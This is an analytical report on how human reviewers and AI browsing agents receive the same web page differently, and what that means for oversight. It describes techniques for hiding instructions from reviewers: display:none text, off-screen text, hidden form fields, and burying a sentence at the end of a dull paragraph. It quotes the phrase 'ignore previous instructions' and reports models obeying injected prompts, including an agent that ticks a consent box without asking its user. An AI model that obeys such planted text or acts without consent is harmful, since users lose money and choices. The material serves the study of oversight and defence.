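# What human reviewers and AI agents each take in from the same page, and what this means for oversight

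## What do a reviewer and an agent each receive from the same page?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. If a user asks for a desk lamp under £40, the model reads a web page, picks an action such as a click, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task complete. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, describe the same loop in agents that browse, operate a desktop, edit code or do research. Software between the model and the browser, which Iqbal (2026) calls the harness in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, converts each page into a form the model can take in and performs the clicks and keystrokes the model proposes. The agent's input is everything the harness gives the model, including pages, files and tool output.

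Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them, so developers and lawmakers want a person to oversee them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, note that the EU's AI Act requires human control over high-risk AI, but that such rules assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. One obstacle, even for a skilled and attentive reviewer, is that the person and the model receive the same page in different forms, and a problem can be in a part that only one of them receives.

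### When a person can check

A person can intervene before the agent reads anything by opening the page or file first, limiting the agent to certain sites, or approving a plan. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks permission by default before it visits a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user is then judging a web address, not the text the agent will find there. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a fuller check in the older version of its browser extension, where the user approves a plan that lists the sites and the approach. The newer side panel has no such plan.

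While the agent works, the user can follow its progress and take over the browser, but only if somebody is there. OpenAI lets a cloud task continue after the user has closed the computer. An earlier product, since withdrawn, had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

Agents differ in when they ask the user for approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser should pause for confirmation before a payment, a booking or another step that is hard to undo. Claude in Chrome asks before each action in manual mode, but its newer side panel defaults to automatic approval, in which Claude checks its own actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user only when needed. Anthropic rules out some actions, including purchases, in every mode.

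Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company, and found that they also reviewed the work afterwards. That suits code, which a developer can usually revert, but it does little for a payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, describes telling a person about an irreversible action after the agent has taken it as notification, not control. The survey also observes that the information people get depends on their position in the process, so somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents take long chains of actions, and recommends a mix of checkpoints, monitoring and batch review.

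### One page in several forms

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says, "You and ChatGPT can see the same page." This is right about which page is open, but it leaves out the form in which the user and ChatGPT each receive it.

Take an invented page that sells a desk lamp for £38. On a laptop, the shopper sees the price and a large orange "Buy now" button. Under the button, in small grey type, a box that is already ticked adds a protection plan for £4 a month. To one side, an advertiser's panel offers a rival lamp under a "Sponsored" badge. A long way down, the ninth paragraph of the returns terms sets a 20% restocking fee. The source code also contains three things that never reach the screen:

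- a sentence telling AI shopping assistants to choose the £65 model, which a style rule (`display: none`) hides
- a line of help for blind visitors, positioned 10,000 pixels to the left of the visible area
- a hidden form field that sets delivery to "express"

A harness could pass this page to the model in any of four page views. Before any trimming, they would hold roughly the following.

| Item | Rendered screen | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
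|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and "Buy now" | Yes, prominent | Yes | Price yes, button often not | Yes | Yes, prominent |
| Ticked protection plan | Yes, small | Yes | Words usually, tick often not | Yes, with the tick | Yes, small |
| Restocking fee | After scrolling | Yes | Yes | Yes | After scrolling |
| "Sponsored" badge, marked `aria-hidden` | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
| Instruction under `display: none` | No | Yes | Depends on the converter | No | No |
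| Off-screen help line | No | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Hidden delivery field | No | Yes | Rarely | No | No |

HTML is the source code from which the browser draws the page, and it keeps all seven items. The main thing it loses is emphasis. The price and the restocking fee are both strings of text, and the rules that make one large and the other small may be in a separate file. Kang and colleagues warn that agents working from the page's structure can take in content that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down for a human visitor. HTML is also bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single form field for a parcel's weight that takes up more than 100 lines.

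Markdown is a light text format with simple marks for headings, links and lists. A converter throws away colour, size and position, and usually most of the form controls. The protection plan shows why that matters. Here it is in HTML, then in a typical Markdown conversion, then in an accessibility tree:

```
<label class="small-grey">
  <input type="checkbox" name="plan" checked>
  Add protection plan, £4 a month
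</label>

Add protection plan, £4 a month

- checkbox "Add protection plan, £4 a month" [checked] [ref=e14]
```

In the Markdown, a choice the shop has already made for the customer looks like an offer. Conversion can also remove attacks, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, had to check that each malicious instruction in their benchmark survived in every view.

Browsers build the accessibility tree, a structured list of a page's elements, for screen readers, and many agents now read it too. The third sample above follows the format in Playwright's *Snapshots*, the documentation for a tool that lets models operate a browser. Each line gives an element's role, its label and a reference that the model can use to click it. The tree leaves out most visual layout. Whether it includes hidden text depends on how the text is hidden. According to web.dev's *Hiding and updating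 content*, the tree omits anything under `display: none` but keeps text that has been moved off the edge of the screen. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* shows an exception, an undisplayed heading that stays in the tree because another element uses it as a label. So the "No" beside the lamp page's concealed instruction is correct only if nothing else on the page uses that text.

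The accessibility tree can also leave out parts of the page. Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility* explains that the attribute `aria-hidden` removes an element from the tree but leaves it on the screen. Developers use it for decorative icons, but if a "Sponsored" badge had the same attribute, the shopper would see the badge and the agent would not receive it from the tree. Iqbal points out that a hidden form field is also absent from the tree but is still submitted with the rest of the form. An agent that reads only the tree could therefore order express delivery without the word "express" appearing in its input. Many sites also have incomplete trees, which is one reason *Building Browser Agents* recommends combining the tree with a screenshot.

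A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. It keeps size, colour and position, and the agent has to scroll to find the restocking fee just as a shopper would. It omits anything the browser does not draw. Search Engine Journal, reporting Google's guidance to developers, describes screenshots as slow and says they use many tokens, the fragments of text or image used to measure a model's input. The increase in tokens looks modest in at least one test, though. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6,720 tokens per step for the tree alone and 7,446 for the tree with a screenshot.

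All four views make it harder to tell who wrote each part of the page. In a browser, strict rules limit what an advertiser's code can do to the shop's own content. Iqbal argues that once the harness turns the page into text, a third party's advert and the shop's checkout button are both just text. Browser security has also assumed that a person looks at each page and performs each action, and neither is true when an agent operates the browser.

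A reviewer may not know which view the agent used. Claude in Chrome, for instance, can request the tree, the plain text or a screenshot (Zenity Labs, *Claude in Chrome*), so its view can change from one step to the next. The reviewer may also see much less than the rendered screen. Someone who follows a cloud task through progress messages in a chat may never see the lamp page.

### Software that trims the page first

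The model may not receive even one complete view of the page. Web pages are long and processing each token takes time and money, so developers often have the harness cut the page down before the model reads it. In WorkArena, a set of office tasks for testing web agents, HTML pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens.

Some cuts are harmless, such as the fixed rule in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), which deletes a piece of text only when it is empty or the element containing it already carries the same words. Other cuts remove information. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) reviews methods that drop whole types of element, and methods that score each element against the task and keep the best matches. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares a "rich" tree with a "simple" one that omits details such as whether a field is required. A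 similar cut could remove the tick on the protection plan but leave the words. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common clean-up step that flattens the containers around related items. On the lamp page, this could leave the rival lamp's price in the same list as the shop's own.

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, smaller model to choose what to cut. The harness numbers every line of the accessibility tree and gives the small model the user's goal. The small model returns the ranges of lines it selects as relevant, and the harness replaces the rest with a note of how many lines were deleted. This removed more than half of the input on average and often more than 80%. An older method cuts off the bottom of a page that is too long. With this method, the restocking fee on the lamp page would be among the first things cut. A reviewer who had read the terms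 might reasonably assume that the agent had taken them into account, even though the model never received them.

Trimming pages for agents may not remain normal. Enomoto and colleagues gave several models the same 330 WorkArena tasks, once with the accessibility tree and once with HTML. GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, completed 55.8% of tasks with the tree and 73.3% with HTML, and appeared to benefit from layout information in the code. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% with the tree to 27.6% with HTML. This is one benchmark on one company's software, and both models are now old. But if stronger models make better use of raw code, developers have a reason to supply it. The HTML took about eight times as many tokens as the tree, and much of the difference is code that no reviewer would see on a screen. Kerboua and colleagues reply that trimming is still useful where cost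 matters, where the model is weak, or where developers want to keep malicious text away from it.

### Instructions, and pages that mislead without them

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in third-party content, such as a web page, an email or a product review, to change what an AI system does when it reads that content. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's text as input, and cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the user.

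The lamp page's hidden sentence about the £65 model is an injection, and attackers already plant such text on live websites. But the instruction doesn't have to be hidden. The same sentence in a customer review would appear on the screen and in all four views.

A page can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents respond to interfaces that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make. The lamp page contains two of the paper's 16 types of dark pattern. The ticked protection plan is a "bad default", a preselected setting that assumes consent. The restocking fee is "hiding information", where the design obscures or delays a detail that could change the decision. In one of the paper's examples, an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to subscribe to a content creator. It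 treated consent to personalised advertising as a condition of subscribing and ticked the box without asking the user. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious commands would have found none.

### The chance of catching a problem

For a reviewer to stop a problem of either kind, four things have to happen in order:

P(caught) = P(displayed) × P(looked at, if displayed) × P(recognised, if looked at) × P(acted on, if recognised)

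"Displayed" means that the item appears somewhere the reviewer could see it, "looked at" that their eyes land on it, "recognised" that they understand it as a problem, and "acted on" that they stop or correct the agent. Each factor counts only the cases that passed the previous one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the protection plan is on the reviewer's screen in 90% of tasks, and that reviewers look at it in half of those, recognise the problem in 60% of the cases where they look, and act in 80% of the cases where they recognise it. They would catch about 22% of cases (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), even though each step succeeds at least half the time. For the instruction under `display: none`, the first factor is zero for anyone watching the rendered page, so they would miss it however careful they were.

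This formula holds by definition when catching an item requires all four steps, and it does not explain why any of them fails. Multiplying a factor from an eye-tracking experiment by one from a study of approval prompts is risky because each factor is conditional, and the people who looked in the first study may differ from those who had the chance to recognise anything in the second. Raising one factor can also lower another. For example, an interface that put all of the lamp page's source code on the screen would raise the first factor to one but probably bring the second close to zero.

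We also have to specify which item the reviewer needs to notice, since a reviewer can miss a passage and still catch its effect. Suppose the agent leaves the protection plan ticked and asks for approval to pay £42. The request leaves out the grey line but includes the total, so a user who asked for a lamp under £40 could still notice the problem. The four factors have to be assessed separately for the total, and they differ again for someone watching the page as the agent works. The three moments of review are not independent chances to catch the problem, because a user who has forgotten the £40 limit will probably miss it at all three.

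## How much agent input is never displayed to people?

The lamp page and its hidden sentence about the £65 model are invented, but real websites contain similar sentences. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed 15,387, very few of which people could see. The study counted only instructions, but agents also read ordinary undisplayed text such as image descriptions, so it doesn't give the percentage of an agent's total input that people never see.

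### Instructions on the public web

Most of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 edition. They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan for internet-connected machines and so can find servers that no other page links to.

To find instructions, the team gathered phrases from earlier research and known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 phrases. These matched text in 31,206 places. About half the matches were harmless, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same words. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected examples and kept the ones that worked as instructions to an AI system. But they accepted all 7,887 matches in headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page, reasoning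 that such phrases were unlikely to appear there by accident.

Confirmed instructions were rare in the Common Crawl data, appearing on about eight pages per million and on only 285 websites. Rates were generally lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, though job listings, shopping and web hosting had higher rates even on some well-ranked sites. An agent that searches job listings is therefore more likely to encounter one than an agent that checks bank balances.

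The researchers then worked out whether a person could see each instruction. Browsers do not display headers, code comments, metadata or structured data (machine-readable facts about a page, mostly for search engines), so the researchers counted any instructions there as not visible. For instructions in the body of a page, they loaded the page in January 2026 and tested whether the text appeared legibly.

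| Location of the instruction | Number | Visible to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, comments, metadata, structured data | 10,779 | No |
| Page body, concealed or obscured | 2,703 | Judged not visible |
| Page body, displayed | 236 | Yes |
| Page body, gone by January 2026 | 1,583 | Unknown |
| Page body, page would not load | 86 | Unknown |

The first row makes up 70% of the total. The 1,583 missing instructions are harder to interpret. Some sites had closed a job listing or changed a form since October. Others may have sent a different page to the researchers' automated browser. The team reloaded pages in an ordinary browser window and checked by hand, but they couldn't determine whether people could once have read an instruction that was now gone.

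Excluding the two unknown rows leaves 13,718 cases, of which 236 (1.7%) are visible. Even if every unknown case had been visible, the share would be only about 12%.

The 1.7% figure needs two adjustments before it is a useful estimate for a typical agent. The first is to exclude headers, which held just over half of all the instructions and appear in none of the four page views described earlier. A model receives those instructions only if its harness passes on the server's full response. Without the headers, the visible share is 236 of 5,831 instructions, or 4%.

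The other adjustment is for the strict visibility test. Text failed if its contrast with the background was too low or if it lay outside the visible part of the window, though a person could probably read some of it by looking closely or scrolling. These two groups overlap, so subtracting them wouldn't give a corrected figure. But browsers never draw 39% of the instructions outside headers, however strict the test is. For an agent that reads HTML, at least that share of these instructions was hidden from human readers, and the true share is probably much higher.

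### Who writes them and why

Site operators put 78% of these instructions on their own sites. Another 20% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as those who post job adverts, and about 1% came from users' comments. Few came from attackers who tamper with other people's websites. Most of the text is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose, and could give one instruction several labels:

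- 8,894 try to disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for random numbers or endless repetition.
- 4,093 try to protect content, for example by forbidding AI companies to train on it or to reuse personal information.
- 3,096 try to expose bots. One asks any AI that writes a job application to begin it with "I AM A BOT".
- 2,632 tell the model to drop its instructions but have no clear further aim.
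- 1,521 promote something, such as a product, a web page or a job candidate.
- 13 ask for secrets, such as the developer's private instructions to the model.

The researchers class disruption as offensive, and content protection and bot detection as defensive, but the two classes can be hard to tell apart. One of their content-protection examples orders the AI to return random numbers and then sets out terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. An owner trying to deter scrapers can write much the same sentence as a vandal. The distinction may also make little difference to the user, since an agent shopping for a lamp receives the same text as a scraper.

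For its report *AI threats in the wild*, Google searched Common Crawl in April 2026 for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people make a final check. The report describes pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend one business over others, and notices telling AI to stay away. One of those notices sends AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners only asked for AI summaries to include extra context for readers. Google also found instructions to steal data or delete a user's files, but most looked like experiments by individuals and few were sophisticated.

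The report contains no total, so it can't confirm the count by Khodayari and colleagues. It does report a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting number, that could be a rise from very few to slightly more.

Both searches missed a lot. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A list of known phrases won't find unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues add that theirs may miss instructions that are in other languages or deliberately disguised. Their search also covered only text, so it couldn't find instructions inside images. Because of these gaps, the count of 15,387 is a minimum.

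The missing cases probably also affect the visible share. People have a reason to hide text like "ignore all previous instructions", because any human visitor would find it odd. They have less reason to hide a plausible customer review that praises a product, and a phrase search would miss that review. So the 1.7% applies to blatant instructions, and people can probably see a larger share of the subtle attempts to influence agents.

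### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions at random, along with the pages that contained them, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to check whether the model had followed the instruction.

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Trial failed |
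|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Playwright snapshot (based on the accessibility tree) | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models complied in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. The researchers think this is because HTML contains clues that an instruction is out of place, such as the comment or style rule around it. Conversion to plain text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

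Compliance might be lower outside plain text for at least two other reasons. First, many HTML pages and full responses were too long for some of the models, so those trials failed before the model could obey anything. Excluding the failed trials raises the HTML figure only to 1.4%, but this may not fully correct for the failures, because the small models were the most likely both to fail and to obey. Second, the model may never have received the instruction in some trials, because some page views leave text out. Snapshots, for example, normally omit comments and headers.

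The two closed-source models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25% of their trials, and the small models did so in 5% of theirs. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

The models only wrote summaries and could not click or buy anything. An agent with tools might be more or less vulnerable, and the models are no longer the newest. The 1.6% average also includes some very crude instructions. A request to print "cabbage" five million times, for example, has little to do with summarising a page, so a model has good reason to ignore it. Research manuscripts provide a test of instructions that fit the task better.

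### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before publishing them, and some reviewers give the file to a chatbot, often against the rules. A PDF can contain text that software extracts but a reader is unlikely to notice, and some authors have used such text to address the chatbot.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts containing hidden prompts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Ten told the model to give a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied a whole outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin doesn't accept the defence that the prompts were traps for reviewers who broke the ban on AI, because a trap would work just as well without asking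 for praise.

Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but thought 18 was an undercount. Authors could hide an instruction in a paper under review and delete it before posting a public version.

A case from November 2026 fits that suspicion. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found an instruction concealed in a figure of a preprint. He found it by searching the file for the word "Ignore" and zooming in on the result, not by reading the figure. The journal version of the paper does not contain the instruction.

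Another concealed prompt did get into print, in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article for breaching editorial policies. The authors confirmed that they had added the prompt to a revised manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

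In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared it misconduct to hide a prompt that seeks a favourable review (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Reviewers could not use AI to produce their reviews that year, but ICML said this did not excuse authors, just as an author may not bribe a reviewer who is forbidden to take bribes. In the same statement, ICML allowed hidden prompts that detect AI use.

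ICML's organisers then used such prompts themselves. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that each submission contained a hidden instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer designated for each paper was among those caught.

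The organisers expected to catch only the most careless offenders, and the count leaves out anyone who found the instruction and removed it. Even so, hundreds of researchers submitted reviews containing phrases from text they had presumably never seen.

In tests before the deadline, most models followed ICML's instruction more than 80% of the time, ten times the worst result in the web trials. The models and documents also differed, but I expect most of the gap comes from what the models were told to do.

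The web instructions mostly told the model to abandon its task. ICML's instructions were to add two phrases to a review the user had already requested, so the model could follow them and still do what the user asked. Lin found something similar in a small test, where hidden requests for praise had no effect once the user explicitly asked for criticism. The low rates on the web are therefore a poor guide to instructions that are compatible with the user's request.

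NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid prompts in its 2026 submissions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer, Sören Auer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible. Auer assumed that the authors had planted them and rejected the first paper, then withdrew the rejection after finding prompts in a second one. So a reviewer who sees the hidden text may still not know who put it there.

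Journals have mostly responded with rules about who may use AI. In July 2025, according to Lin, Elsevier banned it in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use with disclosure. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) forbids sharing manuscripts with unsecured or public AI systems. South Korean guidelines now ban hidden prompts, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). But banning reviewers from using chatbots doesn't help when the conference itself provides AI reviews. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every submission to its 2026 conference an AI review alongside the human ones, so a hidden prompt there could reach a model without any reviewer breaking a rule.

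Hidden prompts have also turned up in court filings. In August 2026, Mike Masnick wrote on the blog Techdirt about a plaintiff without a lawyer who did this and hid more prompts after being caught.

### Undisplayed text with ordinary uses

Most undisplayed text serves ordinary purposes unrelated to manipulation. Screen readers read image descriptions aloud to blind visitors. Structured data gives search engines a product's name and price. Other metadata supplies the title and picture that appear when somebody pastes a link into a messaging app. Developers also leave comments in the code for each other.

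This text can help an agent, but it can also be wrong by accident. Suppose the lamp shop raises its displayed price from £38 to £44 and forgets to update the structured data. An agent that relies on the structured data will report £38. A reviewer who checks the page will see £44 and may conclude that the agent made the number up.

The ordinary uses of undisplayed text also make it harder to defend against injections. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help to identify injections. It probably could as one signal among several, but a detector that flagged all undisplayed text would raise too many false alarms to be useful, since it would flag every page with an image description. Deleting all such text before the model reads the page would stop some attacks, but it would also remove the labels an agent uses to work out what an icon or picture is for.

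### Pages that differ by visitor

The reviewer and the agent may not even receive the same page. Websites routinely change prices, language and adverts according to a visitor's location, account or device. If the agent shops from a remote computer and the reviewer later opens the same address at home, they may get different pages, and neither would see any sign of the difference.

A hostile site can send an instruction to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues warn that Common Crawl would miss the instruction, because its crawler would also get the clean page. The size of this problem is therefore unknown.

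Instructions can also disappear before a person looks for them. Of the instructions the researchers found in page bodies in October 2025, 34% were gone by January. Someone investigating an agent's strange purchase a few months later could visit the right page and find nothing wrong. They would need a copy saved when the agent visited to know what it received.

### What a text-only agent does not receive

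People also see things that some agents miss. An agent that reads only text depends on descriptions of the pictures. If the lamp's photograph has "bulb not included" printed in one corner and its description is "brass desk lamp", only the shopper can see that the lamp needs a bulb. Such an agent also misses a chart with no description, or a "Sponsored" badge that the accessibility tree omits.

Giving the agent screenshots fixes much of this, but it also lets in any instructions inside the images, which the web measurement could not count. Information that people see and the agent misses is easier to oversee than the reverse, because it is on the reviewer's screen, and a careful reviewer who knows that the agent works from text can look for it.

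Reviewers can't see text that the browser never displays, however carefully they read the page. They might notice that the agent has picked the wrong lamp, but to find out why, they would need a display that shows the agent's input or software that searches it for them.

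## Which displayed text do people read, and which do they skip?

A shopper can find the restocking fee by scrolling down the lamp page, but may never look at it. Researchers study this "looked at" factor in the formula with cameras that track people's eyes. Nearly all the people they have studied were students or ordinary web users, and none of those described here was supervising an AI agent. The results therefore show how people tend to read, and a reviewer with a strong reason to be careful might miss less.

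### Fixations, saccades and skipped words

When people read, their eyes pause for about a fifth of a second to take in some text, then jump to the next stopping point. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. Some saccades go back to text the reader has already passed.

Readers never look directly at many of the words on a page. *One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018) cites earlier research in which skilled readers of English skipped about a third of the words. Readers skip about 76% of words with one or two letters, 42% of four-letter words and only 5% of words with nine or ten letters. They may still have read a word they skipped, because people can often identify a short word while looking at its neighbour. The bigger risk for a reviewer is never looking at a whole sentence or paragraph.

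An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates where on the screen they point, between 50 and 1,000 times a second in the studies below. Software then groups these estimates into fixations. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) defined a fixation as the gaze staying within 20 pixels for at least 40 milliseconds. Their pages held a lot of small type, and the equipment could not reliably identify which word a student was looking at, so they measured how long students looked at each half of a paragraph instead.

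Eye tracking doesn't show whether a person understood a word, and people can miss things they look straight at. But readers normally look longer at a rare word than at a common one of the same length, because the rare word takes more work to recognise. When that difference disappears, researchers infer that the reader did not fully process the words.

In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) show how much skimming changes these measures. They asked 28 medical students to read some five-line patient descriptions carefully and skim others for the gist.

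| Average per description | Careful reading | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21.9 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Words per minute | 202 | 471 |
| Fixations | 83 | 38 |
| Length of each fixation | 214 milliseconds | 193 milliseconds |
| Backward saccades | 27 | 11 |

When the students skimmed, they shortened each fixation by only about 10% but made fewer than half as many, so their eyes landed on much less of the text. Older studies of non-medical texts found the same pattern. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (2026) mainly presents a model of eye movements, but it also includes new data in which people under time pressure changed what they skipped and understood less.

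### How much of a page people have time to read

Most visits to web pages are too short for careful reading. *Not Quite the Average* (Weinreich et al., 2008) used software to log how long pages stayed open while 25 people browsed as usual. The median visit lasted 9.4 seconds, or 12.4 seconds for pages the person had not seen before. The new pages that people left within 12 seconds had 430 words on average. Finishing one in that time would mean reading more than 2,000 words a minute.

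Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in website usability, used the same data to estimate how much people could have read. Nielsen (2008), in *How Little Do Users Read?*, first removed visits shorter than four seconds or longer than ten minutes, and pages with fewer than 20 words. That left 45,237 of the 59,573 page views. In a formula fitted to these, the average visit lasts 25 seconds plus 4.4 seconds for every 100 words on the page. The average page view had 593 words, so the average visit to a page of that length would last:

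25 + (4.4 × 5.93) ≈ 51 seconds

The share of the page that somebody could read in 51 seconds depends on their reading speed:

| Reading speed | Words read in 51 seconds | Share of 593 words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words a minute | 170 | 29% |
| 250 words a minute | 213 | 36% |

Nielsen concluded that people have time to read at most 28% of the words on an average page, and that 20% is more likely. The 28% is not a firm maximum, because the published percentages must depend on a step that the article leaves out. The article assumes that its well-educated users read 250 words a minute, and at that speed its formula for the length of a visit gives 36%. The result is close to 28% only at 200 words a minute. Nielsen also writes that people read half the words only on pages of 111 words or fewer, but the formula gives a 111-word page a visit of 30 seconds, which is long enough to read nearly all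 of it.

The 20% is a judgement, because Nielsen lowered the estimate to allow for the time people spend looking at pictures and working out the layout, but didn't calculate how much to lower it. The effect of adding text is easier to check. Each extra 100 words adds 4.4 seconds to the average visit, enough time to read only 18 words at 250 words a minute.

All these figures are based on how long visits lasted, without any eye tracking. Two people who each spend 51 seconds on the lamp page could read different parts of it. Weinreich and colleagues point out that their software couldn't tell whether anybody was looking at an open page, so people spent less time looking than the recorded visits suggest. Nielsen removed the shortest visits, which raised the average time. The data also date from 2005, and the users were browsing for their own purposes. The 20–28% range is therefore a poor estimate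 of the chance that a reviewer will look at a particular sentence.

Nielsen's article mentions earlier usability research in which people read only about 10% of the terms and conditions they had supposedly agreed to. This result is closer to the restocking fee case.

### Where skimmers spend their time

Reading only a fifth of a page would matter less if people picked the most important parts. Duggan and Payne tested whether they do. They gave students a little over five minutes for each of two articles, one on hypnosis and one on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each article had about 3,000 words split into 11 pages, so finishing it would have required reading 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed the whole of one article and read only half of the other at normal speed.

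The students then judged whether 54 statements about each article were true or false. Some statements covered the main ideas, some covered minor details, and some required an inference. Duggan and Payne ran four versions of the experiment, each with 32 new students. The versions differed in which half of the text the students read at normal speed and in how the pages linked to each other.

| Experiment | Text read at normal speed | Did skimming improve memory for main ideas? | For details? |
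|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | Yes | No |
| 2 | First or second half of every paragraph | No | No |
| 3A | Half the topics, on a site with few links between pages | No | No |
| 3B | Half the topics, on a site with more links | Yes | No |

Skimming helped with main ideas in two of the four experiments, and it never reliably helped with details or inferences. In Experiment 2, students who read an arbitrary half of every paragraph remembered the main ideas about as well as skimmers did, so skimming may help mostly because readers sample the whole article, and less because they spot the important parts.

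Duggan and Payne (2011) later took a more favourable view of skimming in *Skim reading by satisficing*. They reanalysed the eye-tracking recordings and concluded that skimmers did direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory of it. Because they reused the earlier recordings, their paper isn't independent confirmation.

The lack of any gain for details matters more for oversight, because many of the things reviewers need to catch are details. A shopper could skim the lamp page, correctly remember a brass lamp for £38, and know nothing about the protection plan. In two of the experiments, skimming also made students more likely to call a statement true, and the researchers note that in the first of these, this applied to false statements too. If reviewers do the same, they may be too willing to accept an agent's summary of a page they have skimmed.

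In Experiment 2, skimmers looked longer per word at the first half of a paragraph than at the second, and longer at paragraphs near the top of the page than at those further down. In all four experiments, they spent longer on earlier pages than on later ones.

Duggan and Payne explain this with satisficing. A reader starts a paragraph and roughly tracks how quickly it provides useful information. When that rate drops below a threshold, the reader jumps to the start of the next paragraph. A reader who is short of time sets a higher threshold and so leaves sooner. Readers therefore start most paragraphs but leave many unfinished.

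Readers' preference for the tops of pages and for earlier pages needs a further explanation. Duggan and Payne suggest that later passages often repeat what earlier ones made clear, and that writers tend to put important points first. Readers may also judge the whole page or document while judging a paragraph, and become less patient with all of it.

The account fits the eye movements, but it is hard to test. Duggan and Payne acknowledge they don't know how readers measure information gain or decide where one chunk of text ends. A simple habit of reading the start of every paragraph would produce a similar pattern. Running out of time may also explain some of the neglect of later pages, since students opened only about nine of the 11 pages on average in the first two experiments.

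If the satisficing account is roughly right, the end of a dull paragraph is a good place to hide something. A seller could put the sentence about the £65 model in ordinary black type after four lines about the lamp's packaging, and a reviewer in a hurry might leave the paragraph before reaching it. None of these experiments tested deliberately buried text, though.

The preference for the top of the page doesn't appear in every study. In Strukelj and Niehorster's study, people asked to skim spread their time fairly evenly down the page, but the texts had only 146 words and the readers had no time limit. People probably favour the top more when there is too much to read.

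### What changes when people are told to check

Strukelj and Niehorster studied how instructions change reading. They gave 60 native Swedish speakers, aged 18 to 29, two short texts under each of four instructions: read to understand (regular reading), read very thoroughly, skim, or look for spelling errors. Participants knew that five multiple-choice questions would follow each text. The table compares the last three instructions with regular reading.

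| Instruction | Time on the text | Fixations | Saccades | Change in score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read very thoroughly | Longer | About the same length | Longer | +0.35 |
| Skim | Shorter | Shorter | Longer | −0.69 |
| Look for spelling errors | Longer | Longer | Shorter | −0.72 |

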